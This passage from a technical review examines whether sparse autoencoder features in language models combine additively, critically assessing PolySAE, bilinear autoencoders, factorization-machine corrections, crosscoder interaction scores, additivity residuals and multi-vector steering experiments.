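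PolySAE did not reconstruct activations more accurately than ordinary autoencoders. Its squared error was higher in seven of twelve comparisons, lower in three and the same in two. Replacing the real activations with its reconstructions preserved the models' predictions about as well as using ordinary autoencoders' reconstructions. The lack of improvement is surprising if products are an important part of activations. PolySAE can represent everything a linear decoder can, so any large components that only products could supply should have given it an advantage.

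The better F1 scores could instead come from how PolySAE's other constraints shape the latents. In GPT-2 Small, making the shared coordinates orthogonal raised the score from 75.0 to 77.9. All the versions compared had product terms. Testing a linear decoder with the same orthogonal coordinates would show how much of the gain requires products.

### Pair counts and product weights

Koromilas and colleagues also claim that the products represent composition "largely independent of surface statistics". For each pair of latents in GPT-2 Small, they calculated the weight of the quadratic term from λ₂ and the length of the pair's direction. Across a million web texts, this weight had a correlation of only 0.06 with the number of tokens on which both latents were active. For an ordinary autoencoder, the covariance of two latents' strengths had a correlation of 0.82 with the same kind of count.

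These two correlations measure different things. The product weight is a parameter of the decoder, while the covariance is itself a co-occurrence statistic:

covariance = average of zᵢzⱼ − (average of zᵢ) × (average of zⱼ)

The first average equals the share of tokens on which both latents are active, multiplied by their average product on those tokens. If that average product is 4, the first average is 0.04 when both latents are active on 1% of tokens and 0.08 when they are active on 2%. So a high correlation with the count is unsurprising, whatever the decoder has learned. The covariance of PolySAE's own latents would probably correlate with their counts too. A fairer comparison would use a parameter of the ordinary decoder, such as the dot product of two latents' directions.

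The product weights could also follow PMI, which allows for how common each latent is, and still have a low correlation with raw counts.

Product weights could come from three-way statistics even if they had a low correlation with every pair statistic. In the earlier example with words a, b and c, changing the number of windows with all three while keeping every pair count the same moved the phrase's leftover from −0.92 to 1.16. Product weights that reproduced such leftovers perfectly could therefore be unrelated to pair frequency. The correlation of 0.06 is evidence against the simpler idea that PolySAE gives large products to pairs just because they are frequent.

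A direct test would calculate, for each pair of latents, the variance of their association over possible next tokens. It would then correlate this variance with the product weight among pairs with similar frequencies and strengths. Rare combinations would make the variance look too large, so the estimate would need the split-half correction described earlier. A strong correlation would link the products to three-way statistics, and a well-measured correlation near zero would support Koromilas and colleagues.

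Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause, because the latents come from a model that has already learned from the text. A more decisive experiment would be to train three language models on artificial texts with the same single-word and pair counts, but with a, b and c appearing together in 10, 25 or 80 windows. If the product of a and b comes from three-way statistics, it should lower the score of c in the first model, have little effect in the second and raise the score in the third. If the product has the same effect in all three, it must have another source, such as nonlinear layers, which produced small interactions from additive data in the work of Houghton and colleagues.

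### What the products respond to

The qualitative examples are suggestive but don't show where the brand feature comes from. In a sentence about beer and espresso, PolySAE's latents for "star" and "coffee" are both active on "Starbucks". Either the word "espresso" or the model's existing knowledge of the brand could have activated "coffee". If knowledge of the brand activated it, the product of the two latents doesn't explain how the model got from the name to the brand, because "coffee" already depends on recognizing the brand.

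Koromilas and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to judge 70,000 pairs of latents with non-negligible product weights. It rated how well texts that activated both latents matched a combined concept, and 8,550 pairs (12%) scored above 0.9. They count these pairs as additional concepts represented by PolySAE. But a text that activates latents for "genetic" and "modified" is likely to be about genetic modification, whether or not the decoder multiplies the two latents. Rating pairs with weak product weights in the same way would show how often pairs score highly without a strong product.

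The steering tests did not use the products. For each of 27 combined concepts, Koromilas and colleagues added the two latents' ordinary directions to GPT-2's activations while it generated text from 12 prompts. This raised the target word in the model's ranking of next tokens in 230 of the 324 cases and lowered it in 3. PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of the 27 concepts.

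These results show that PolySAE's linear directions are useful for steering, but not that its interaction directions are. In one example, the prompt was about a controversial cross-border pipeline, and adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model write "Keystone XL". The ordinary autoencoder's directions produced "Trans Mountain pipeline", which is also a Canadian oil pipeline. One could test the interaction by adding the quadratic term's direction by itself and comparing its effect with that of a random vector of the same length.

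### Other uses of products

Other methods apply products at different points:

- Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, multiply the coordinates of the activation itself.
- Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, multiplies latents to correct the errors of a sparse autoencoder.
- *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) has no product terms, but measures how latents share the model's neurons.

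| Method | What goes in | What training fits |
|---|---|---|
| PolySAE | The activation | The activation, using latents and their products |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Products of the activation's coordinates | The same products |
| Factorization machine | The strengths of an autoencoder's latents | The part of the activation that the autoencoder misses |
| Crosscoder | Activations from many layers | Those activations, using one shared list of strengths |

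### Products of coordinates

The pairwise products xᵢxⱼ of an activation with 1,024 coordinates form a table of about a million entries. Each latent in Dooms and Gauderis's autoencoder multiplies two linear readouts of the activation, and the decoder approximates the table from the latents. A mathematical shortcut gives the error without writing out the whole table.

These products can be large even when the activation has no interaction. Suppose it is the sum z₁(1, 0) + z₂(0, 1). The table of products is then

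| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | z₁² | z₁z₂ |
| Second coordinate | z₁z₂ | z₂² |

The product z₁z₂ appears because both features are present, even though the activation is purely additive, so a strong bilinear latent is not evidence of a non-additive feature. The method is better suited to finding curved features. If the months lie on a circle of radius 1, x₁² + x₂² equals 1 for every month, so one latent that adds the two squares can respond to the whole circle.

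Dooms and Gauderis used the method to search for curves and other shapes in Qwen3-0.6B. They inspected about 50 groups of latents, and roughly half seemed to have nonlinear structure.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, compared three versions of a bilinear autoencoder on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Each latent was a single squared readout in the first version, a weighted sum of a few squared readouts in the second, and an unrestricted quadratic function in the third. Reconstruction improved with each version, as expected, since each includes the previous one as a special case. Most latents in the second version needed no more than five dimensions. The researchers did not test whether removing these latents changes the model's output, leaving that to future work.

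They also measured how far the latents depend on the training settings. When only the sparsity penalty differed, individual latents agreed by just 15% to 50%. The spaces spanned by all the latents agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. The following identity illustrates how both can be true:

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

One autoencoder could use the squares on the left and another the squares on the right, and both would represent the same total. So the overall set of products is fairly stable, but individual product latents are not unique. Dooms and Gauderis reported more than 99% agreement between runs with different random starts, but this figure also describes the whole reconstruction, not individual latents.

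### Identity and integration

Claflin proposes that activations contain two components, one for which features are present and another for how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". To look for the second component, Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then used a factorization machine to predict the autoencoder's errors from the strengths of its latents.

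The factorization machine has a linear part and a part for pairs. The pair part gives each latent a list of 300 numbers, vᵢ. For two latents with strengths f₁ and f₂, it calculates

½((v₁f₁ + v₂f₂)² − (v₁f₁)² − (v₂f₂)²) = v₁v₂f₁f₂

Subtracting the squares means that a latent active alone contributes nothing to the pair part, unlike in PolySAE.

The correction reduced the error by 23%, with the linear part accounting for 95.5% of that reduction and the products for 4.5%. The linear part does not require a separate integration component, because an ordinary decoder could produce the same output. If the decoder multiplies the strengths f by a matrix D and the correction multiplies them by W, the total is (D + W)f. The comparison used only the 250 strongest latents, so much of the linear correction may have compensated for the omitted ones.

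In a second version, Claflin trained the autoencoder and the factorization machine together, which reduced the error by 41% compared with an ordinary autoencoder. Claflin also measured how much each reconstruction distorted the language model's next-token probabilities. The linear part alone reduced this distortion by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. In the abstract, Claflin attributes 16.5% of the improvement to the products, which is 8.6 divided by 51.9. But adding the products to the linear part increases the reduction by only one percentage point.

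The products may still affect behaviour. Claflin used another sparse autoencoder to divide the integration component into 7,500 features and chose one that responded strongly to combinations of formality and emotion. Changing its strength affected the scores of formal and casual words differently depending on whether they were emotional (p = 0.027). The linear part had no such effect. This is modest evidence from one selected feature, which another training run might not find. The gain over the linear part is also small, so the products could be a distinct component of the model or just a slightly better fit.

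### Interactions between crosscoder latents

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations at many layers from one shared set of latent activations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* measures how much of a model's computation a crosscoder can explain if each latent acts separately. The measure comes from the study of compact proofs. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves how well it performs there, but a good understanding of the model should allow a proof that takes less computation.

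Such a proof has to track how each layer changes the crosscoder's reconstruction. To simplify the calculation, the paper keeps only the latent with the largest input for each neuron, called the dominant latent, and treats the others as error. Changing a ReLU's input by some amount cannot change its output by more than that amount. Each other latent's interaction score is therefore the size of its input to the neuron, multiplied by the length of the neuron's output weights and a scaling factor.

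The score limits the possible error but does not measure the interaction term. Suppose a neuron has no bias, receives 3 from the dominant latent and 1 from another, and has output weights of length 1. Its output is 4, which equals the sum of its outputs for each latent alone, so the interaction is zero even though the score before scaling is 1. If the second input is −1 instead, the output is 2 and the separate outputs add up to 3, so the interaction is −1, but the score is still 1.

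The paper compared this score with the Shapley-Taylor index, which measures interactions more directly by adding latents in many different orders. Ablations based on the two measures gave similar results, and the new score takes much less computation. The new score can also be used to group latents with related meanings. When GPT-4o had to choose which of five descriptions belonged to the same group as some examples, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The full proof still gives no useful guarantee for a whole language model, because the errors are too large.

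Most of the experiments used a small language model trained on children's stories. In the standard crosscoder, the dominant latent supplied about 30% of a neuron's input, measured by absolute value. A training penalty on the other latents raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. With a suitable penalty, keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the performance of the full reconstruction, compared with 10% in the standard crosscoder. Descriptions of the latents were about as accurate with the penalty as without it, but stronger penalties made the full reconstruction worse.

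The language model was the same throughout, so the amount of interaction depended on the dictionary. A high score in one crosscoder could result from how it divides the activation into latents. The evidence for an interaction in the model would be stronger if the interaction also appeared in other crosscoders with similar reconstruction loss, including those trained to avoid interactions.

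## Whether the effects of features on behaviour add up

A model's output can contain an interaction even if the activation behind it is additive, as in the "December" and "Christmas" example. Removing two latents together can therefore change the output by more or less than the sum of the changes from removing each one separately.

Suppose an activation is (1, 0) for "star", (0, 1) for "bucks" and (1, 1) for both, and later layers compute the score of "latte" as

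x₁ + x₂ + 3 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The score is 0 with neither word, 1 with either word alone and 5 with both. The extra 3 over the sum of the separate effects comes entirely from the ReLU, so it is not evidence of a brand feature in the activation.

Conversely, if the activation for both words is (1, 1, 1) and the score is x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃, the scores are again 0, 1, 1 and 5. In a sparse autoencoder with one latent for each coordinate, the effects of the latents would then add up exactly, although the third latent represents a non-additive feature.

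| Activation for both words | Later layers | Do the words interact in the activation? | Do the latents interact in the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Nonlinear | No | Yes |
| (1, 1, 1) | Linear | Yes | No |

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits each latent's contribution into a parallel part, which lies along one dominant direction of the activations, and an orthogonal part, so the two parts add up exactly to the whole. For 50 influential latents in Pythia-1.4B, removing the parallel parts one at a time raised the loss by a total of 0.564, and removing the orthogonal parts raised it by 2.347. These increases add up to 2.911, but removing the whole contributions raised the loss by only 2.676. Some of the difference could come from the loss function, which is nonlinear in the model's scores.

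### The additivity residual

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how well the effects of individual latents predict their joint effect. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token position. They kept some of these latents' contributions, removed the others, and let the rest of the model run normally. They left everything else in the activation unchanged, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 latents gives the original activation.

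They then fitted a formula with a constant and one effect per latent to the resulting scores. The additivity residual, SAR₁, is the share of the variance in the scores that the best such formula doesn't explain, with every subset of latents weighted equally. SAR₂ is the share still unexplained after adding an effect for every pair of latents.

With two latents, SAR₁ is the share of the variance in a balanced two-by-two table that is due to the interaction. For the scores 0, 1, 1 and 5, this is the 15% calculated earlier.

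With more than two latents, the surplus for a pair can depend on which other latents are present. Ma and colleagues average the surplus over all those possibilities and then square it. If two latents reinforce each other when a third is present and weaken each other by the same amount when it is absent, their average surplus is zero, and the effect counts as a three-way interaction.

SAR₁ is exactly zero if the later layers and the final score together compute a linear function plus a constant over the activations tested. To check this, Ma and colleagues replaced the model's behaviour with a linear readout of the edited activation and measured a residual below 10⁻¹².

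They also prove that SAR₁ limits how badly the best additive formula can rank subsets. If the formula puts two subsets in the wrong order, its error in predicting the difference between their scores is at least as large as the true difference. The residual is therefore at least the share of the total squared differences that comes from pairs in the wrong order. The residual can also be much larger than that share. For the scores 0, 1, 1 and 5, the formula predicts −0.75, 1.75, 1.75 and 4.25, so it ranks the subsets correctly but still has a residual of 0.15.

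### Small residuals and useful pairs

Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, so Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt. They fitted the formulas to 256 of these subsets and tested them on the other 128. For each of six behaviours, the table gives the median residual over 1,000 prompts as a percentage of the variance. The layers are about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through each model.

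| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Identifying an indirect object | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Deciding which number is greater | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Single effects therefore explain about 92% to 98% of the variance in these cases. However, the median residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour that Ma and colleagues tested, so the effects never added up exactly.

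Residuals were usually larger in earlier layers, partly because more nonlinear layers follow an early edit. For copying in Mistral, the median was 18% at layer 8 and 2% at layer 24. In Llama, however, the residual for copying rose from 20% at layer 8 to 26% at layer 27.

Adding pairs improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of the three models and six behaviours. Ma and colleagues measured rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the test subsets. Its average rose from 0.9782 with single effects to 0.9959 with pairs. Single effects were already enough for a rough ordering, but pairs helped more with finding the subset that gives the highest score. On average, the subset that the additive formula ranked first fell short of the best one by 2.7% of the range of scores, and adding pairs reduced this shortfall to 0.5%.

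The extra coefficients alone do not explain the improvement. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair effects with 120 randomly chosen three-way effects, the predictions were worse in all 18 cases. This does not show that all the triples together matter less than the pairs, because the comparison included every pair but only about a fifth of the 560 possible triples.

A more accurate reconstruction does not guarantee more additive effects. Ma and colleagues compared six autoencoders for one layer of Gemma-3 1B. On prompts with a larger residual, the additive formula was more often wrong about whether a removal would raise or lower the score, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. These errors had little correlation with reconstruction error (−0.11 to −0.01).

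### Mixing the latents

Low residuals could reflect the smoothness of the later layers instead of anything special about the latents. To separate the two, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same total. With three contributions a, b and c, one such set of mixtures is

(2b + 2c − a)/3, (2a + 2c − b)/3, (2a + 2b − c)/3

The mixtures still add up to a + b + c, so keeping all of them leaves the activation unchanged. Removing random subsets of the mixtures changes the activation by the same average squared amount as removing random subsets of the original latents. The original latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 comparisons, though the gap varied widely. Each comparison used 100 prompts, with eight random mixtures per prompt.

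| Model and behaviour | Original latents | Mixtures | Prompts on which the originals did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, greater number | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma, indirect object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, greater number | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

The last row is close to a tie, but the overall pattern shows that the choice of directions matters. It does not show that the latents match units the model uses. If one latent has most of the effect on a behaviour, the score takes roughly two values, with and without that latent, and an additive formula fits two values perfectly however nonlinear the later layers are. Mixing spreads the latent's effect over many directions, which exposes the nonlinearity. A fairer control would use mixtures in which a few directions still have most of the effect.

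### Shapley values and interaction indices

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, is an older way to divide a joint effect among its causes. It is the average change a cause makes when added, taken over every possible order of adding the causes. For the scores 0, 1, 1 and 5, adding "star" first raises the score by 1 and adding it second raises it by 4, so its Shapley value is 2.5. "Bucks" also gets 2.5, and the two values add up to 5. These values include the surplus of 3, split equally between the words.

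Interaction indices assign separate values to pairs and larger groups. *Faith-Shap* (2022) defines these values as the coefficients of a weighted fit to the scores, which includes groups up to a chosen size. When the fit includes pairs, it gives 1 to each word in the example and 3 to the pair.

The additive formula behind SAR₁ also comes from a fit, but one that weights subsets differently from the fit that produces Shapley values. The Shapley fit has to match the scores for the empty set and the full set exactly. In the example, it predicts 0, 2.5, 2.5 and 5, so all its error is on the two single words, while the formula behind SAR₁ has an error of 0.75 in every cell. With 16 latents, the Shapley fit gives a subset with one latent 3,432 times as much weight as a subset with eight.

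Ma and colleagues weight all subsets equally so that the presence of one latent is independent of the presence of another. The Shapley weights break this independence, so the variance no longer divides into separate shares for single effects, pairs and larger groups. An index shows which latents interact, whereas the residual shows how much an explanation leaves out if it stops at single effects or at pairs. The residual cannot be calculated from the lower-order coefficients, because a three-way effect can change it without changing any of them.

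### What removal can and cannot show

Most of the edited activations are unlike anything the model normally produces. Of the 65,536 subsets, only 137 leave out two latents or fewer, and the average subset leaves out eight. Some combinations, such as the latent for "short" without any representation of its first letter, may be impossible in real text. An interaction that appears only in such activations might play no part in ordinary processing.

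The residual also depends on the size of the edit. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases. This is expected if the later layers are smooth, because halving two small changes halves their separate effects but reduces their interaction, and therefore the residual, to about a quarter.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) shows how the effects of strong edits can be mistaken for interactions between features. In a small test, suppressing any two of three latents made a model's explanation of an engine incoherent, although most answers about recipes and tyres remained readable. But suppressing any one of the three at twice the strength also ruined the engine explanation, so the total size of the edit may have mattered more than the combination of latents.

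The residual also depends on which latents the experiment includes. In Gemma-3 1B, the residual for deciding which number is greater rose from 0.046 with six latents to 0.087 with twenty. If a dictionary has a latent for "Starbucks", the brand counts as a single effect, but without that latent, representing it might take a pair of latents. The residual can therefore be low however many non-additive features there are, as long as each has its own latent.

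Fitting higher-order effects requires much more data. The formula has 17 coefficients with single effects, 137 with pairs and 697 with triples, and this last number exceeds the 384 subsets that Ma and colleagues sampled. Adding pairs improved the ranking in all 18 cases when at least 224 subsets were used for fitting, but in only 9 cases with 160 subsets. The estimate of SAR₂ still changed by about 21% between 224 and 256 subsets, so the improvement in ranking is more reliable than the exact size of the remaining error.

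### Steering with several directions

When researchers steer a model with several directions at once, the effect of each direction alone can be a poor guide to the combined effect. Ma and colleagues took 16 previously published directions for improving Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They steered the model with 1,024 combinations of these directions and measured its accuracy on 1,400 questions. They used half the combinations to fit the formulas and half to test them.

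| Formula | Unexplained variance | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 64% | 0.5874 |
| Single effects and pairs | 39% | 0.7790 |

Including pairs helped much more than in the removal experiments, partly because single effects left more to explain. The effects could be less additive here because each direction enters at a different layer, from 12 to 30, so the model has already processed the earlier ones when it reaches the later ones. Using accuracy, a coarser measure than a score, could also make the effects less additive, because a change matters only if it alters which answer ranks first.

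Adding pairs raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry but lowered it for economics, engineering, law and mathematics. Each subject had only 100 questions, and a formula with 137 coefficients can fit patterns that do not carry over to new combinations.

Other work on steering gives mixed results. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a single pair of traits whose side effects on a third added up exactly. Without steering, a model scored 2.8 for carelessness. A vector for inventiveness raised the score by 0.7, and one for nervousness raised it by 7.7. With both vectors the score was 11.2, the sum of the three numbers. By contrast, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that applying two vectors at once reduced expression of the intended traits by at least 15% with every method tested, and that one trait often dominated.

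Such a reduction can be ordinary interference rather than an interaction. *ORBIT* (2026) found a cosine similarity of −0.45 between its vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If both vectors in a pair have length 1, adding them gives a linear readout along either direction of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 for the first pair and 1.46 for the second. One could predict this interference by measuring how each vector affects the other trait, and only a departure from that prediction would be an interaction.

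### Describing two features at once

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe a latent from its dictionary direction alone. They added the direction to the model's activations at one layer and fine-tuned the later layers so that the model produced a short description. They also tried adding two directions at once, each at half the usual strength.

| Description of one latent | Description of the other | Description of both together |
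|---|---|---|
| River names and descriptions | Overflowing | River overflow |
| Love and enthusiasm | Coffee and its contexts | Love of coffee |
| Coffee and its contexts | Morning time | Morning coffee |
| Exhaustion and fatigue | Deadlines and timeframes | Deadlines and exhaustion |

The activation receives a plain sum, so any relation between the two concepts must come from the later layers. The description "river overflow" links its two concepts, while "deadlines and exhaustion" just lists them. But a language model that has detected "river" and "overflowing" separately could easily combine them into a natural phrase, so these descriptions are weak evidence that the original model represents the combination.

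The examples are also highly selected. Meng and colleagues show seven pairs and give no success rate for a wider sample. Even descriptions of single latents are unreliable. The best version agreed with reference descriptions for 52.3% to 80.5% of latents, depending on the test set, and the language model judging agreement also accepted closely associated concepts. A more demanding test would add the directions for "star" and "coffee" and check whether the description mentions Starbucks, which neither direction should produce alone.

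### Predicting errors from angles

The angle between two concepts might also indicate whether a model can use them together. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, proposed that models make more mistakes when the directions for two concepts overlap, because each concept makes the other harder to recover. They measure overlap using only the separate parts, so they can calculate it before running the model on the combined question. For "the birth year of the author of *1984*", for example, they compared the activations for two questions, one about the author of *1984* and one about George Orwell's birth year. For two directions, their score depends on the size of the cosine similarity but not its sign.

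Lu and colleagues included only questions whose two parts the model could answer separately. Even so, Llama-3.2-3B failed on 78.4% of the combined questions. They ranked the questions by overlap and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the ranking put errors first. A random ranking would score 0.784, and theirs scored 0.873. The correlation between overlap and correct answers was −0.21, so overlap accounts for only about 4% of the variation between questions. The ranking also beat chance in OLMo-7B (0.836 against 0.786) and Qwen2.5-14B (0.699 against 0.603).

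These results depend on how one calculates the angles. Lu and colleagues first subtracted the average activation for each broad type of prompt, because differences between types would otherwise dominate. Without this step, the correlation in Llama was +0.18 instead of −0.21. They grouped the prompts by inspection for Llama and automatically for the other two models, so the result is less likely to depend on a convenient choice of groups.

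A second test compared the activation for a fact stated in English with the directions typical of another language to predict whether the model could recall the fact in that language. In Llama-3.2-3B, the resulting ranking beat chance in all ten languages. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B had one exception each. In Llama-2-7B, the improvement over chance was not significant for Japanese. In Qwen2.5-14B, the ranking was slightly worse than chance for Chinese, possibly because the model stores some facts directly in Chinese.

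Lu and colleagues found that overlap between concepts predicts failure, which is different from non-additivity. To answer the question about the author of *1984*, a model has to use the result of one step in the next, so even a correct answer may require an interaction. They also did not change the angles to see whether the errors changed, so overlapping concepts could be harder to combine for some other reason, such as being easy to confuse.

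To compare geometry with the training data, Lu and colleagues trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial task in which commands such as "jump twice" correspond to sequences of actions. In 11 of 13 settings, overlap correlated more strongly with errors than did either the average frequency of the concepts or how often they occurred together. Both of these statistics are simple averages, so the comparison does not rule out a role for PMI or for statistics of three or more words.

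Lu and colleagues then trained networks on identical data with different random starting points, and kept 75 that made enough errors to analyse. For each network, they ranked all 75 sets of angles by how well they predicted that network's errors. On average, a network's own angles ranked 42nd from the worst, compared with 38th expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008), so the training data do not completely determine the part of the geometry that predicts errors. But the difference is small, which suggests that most of what the angles predict is common to networks trained on the same data.
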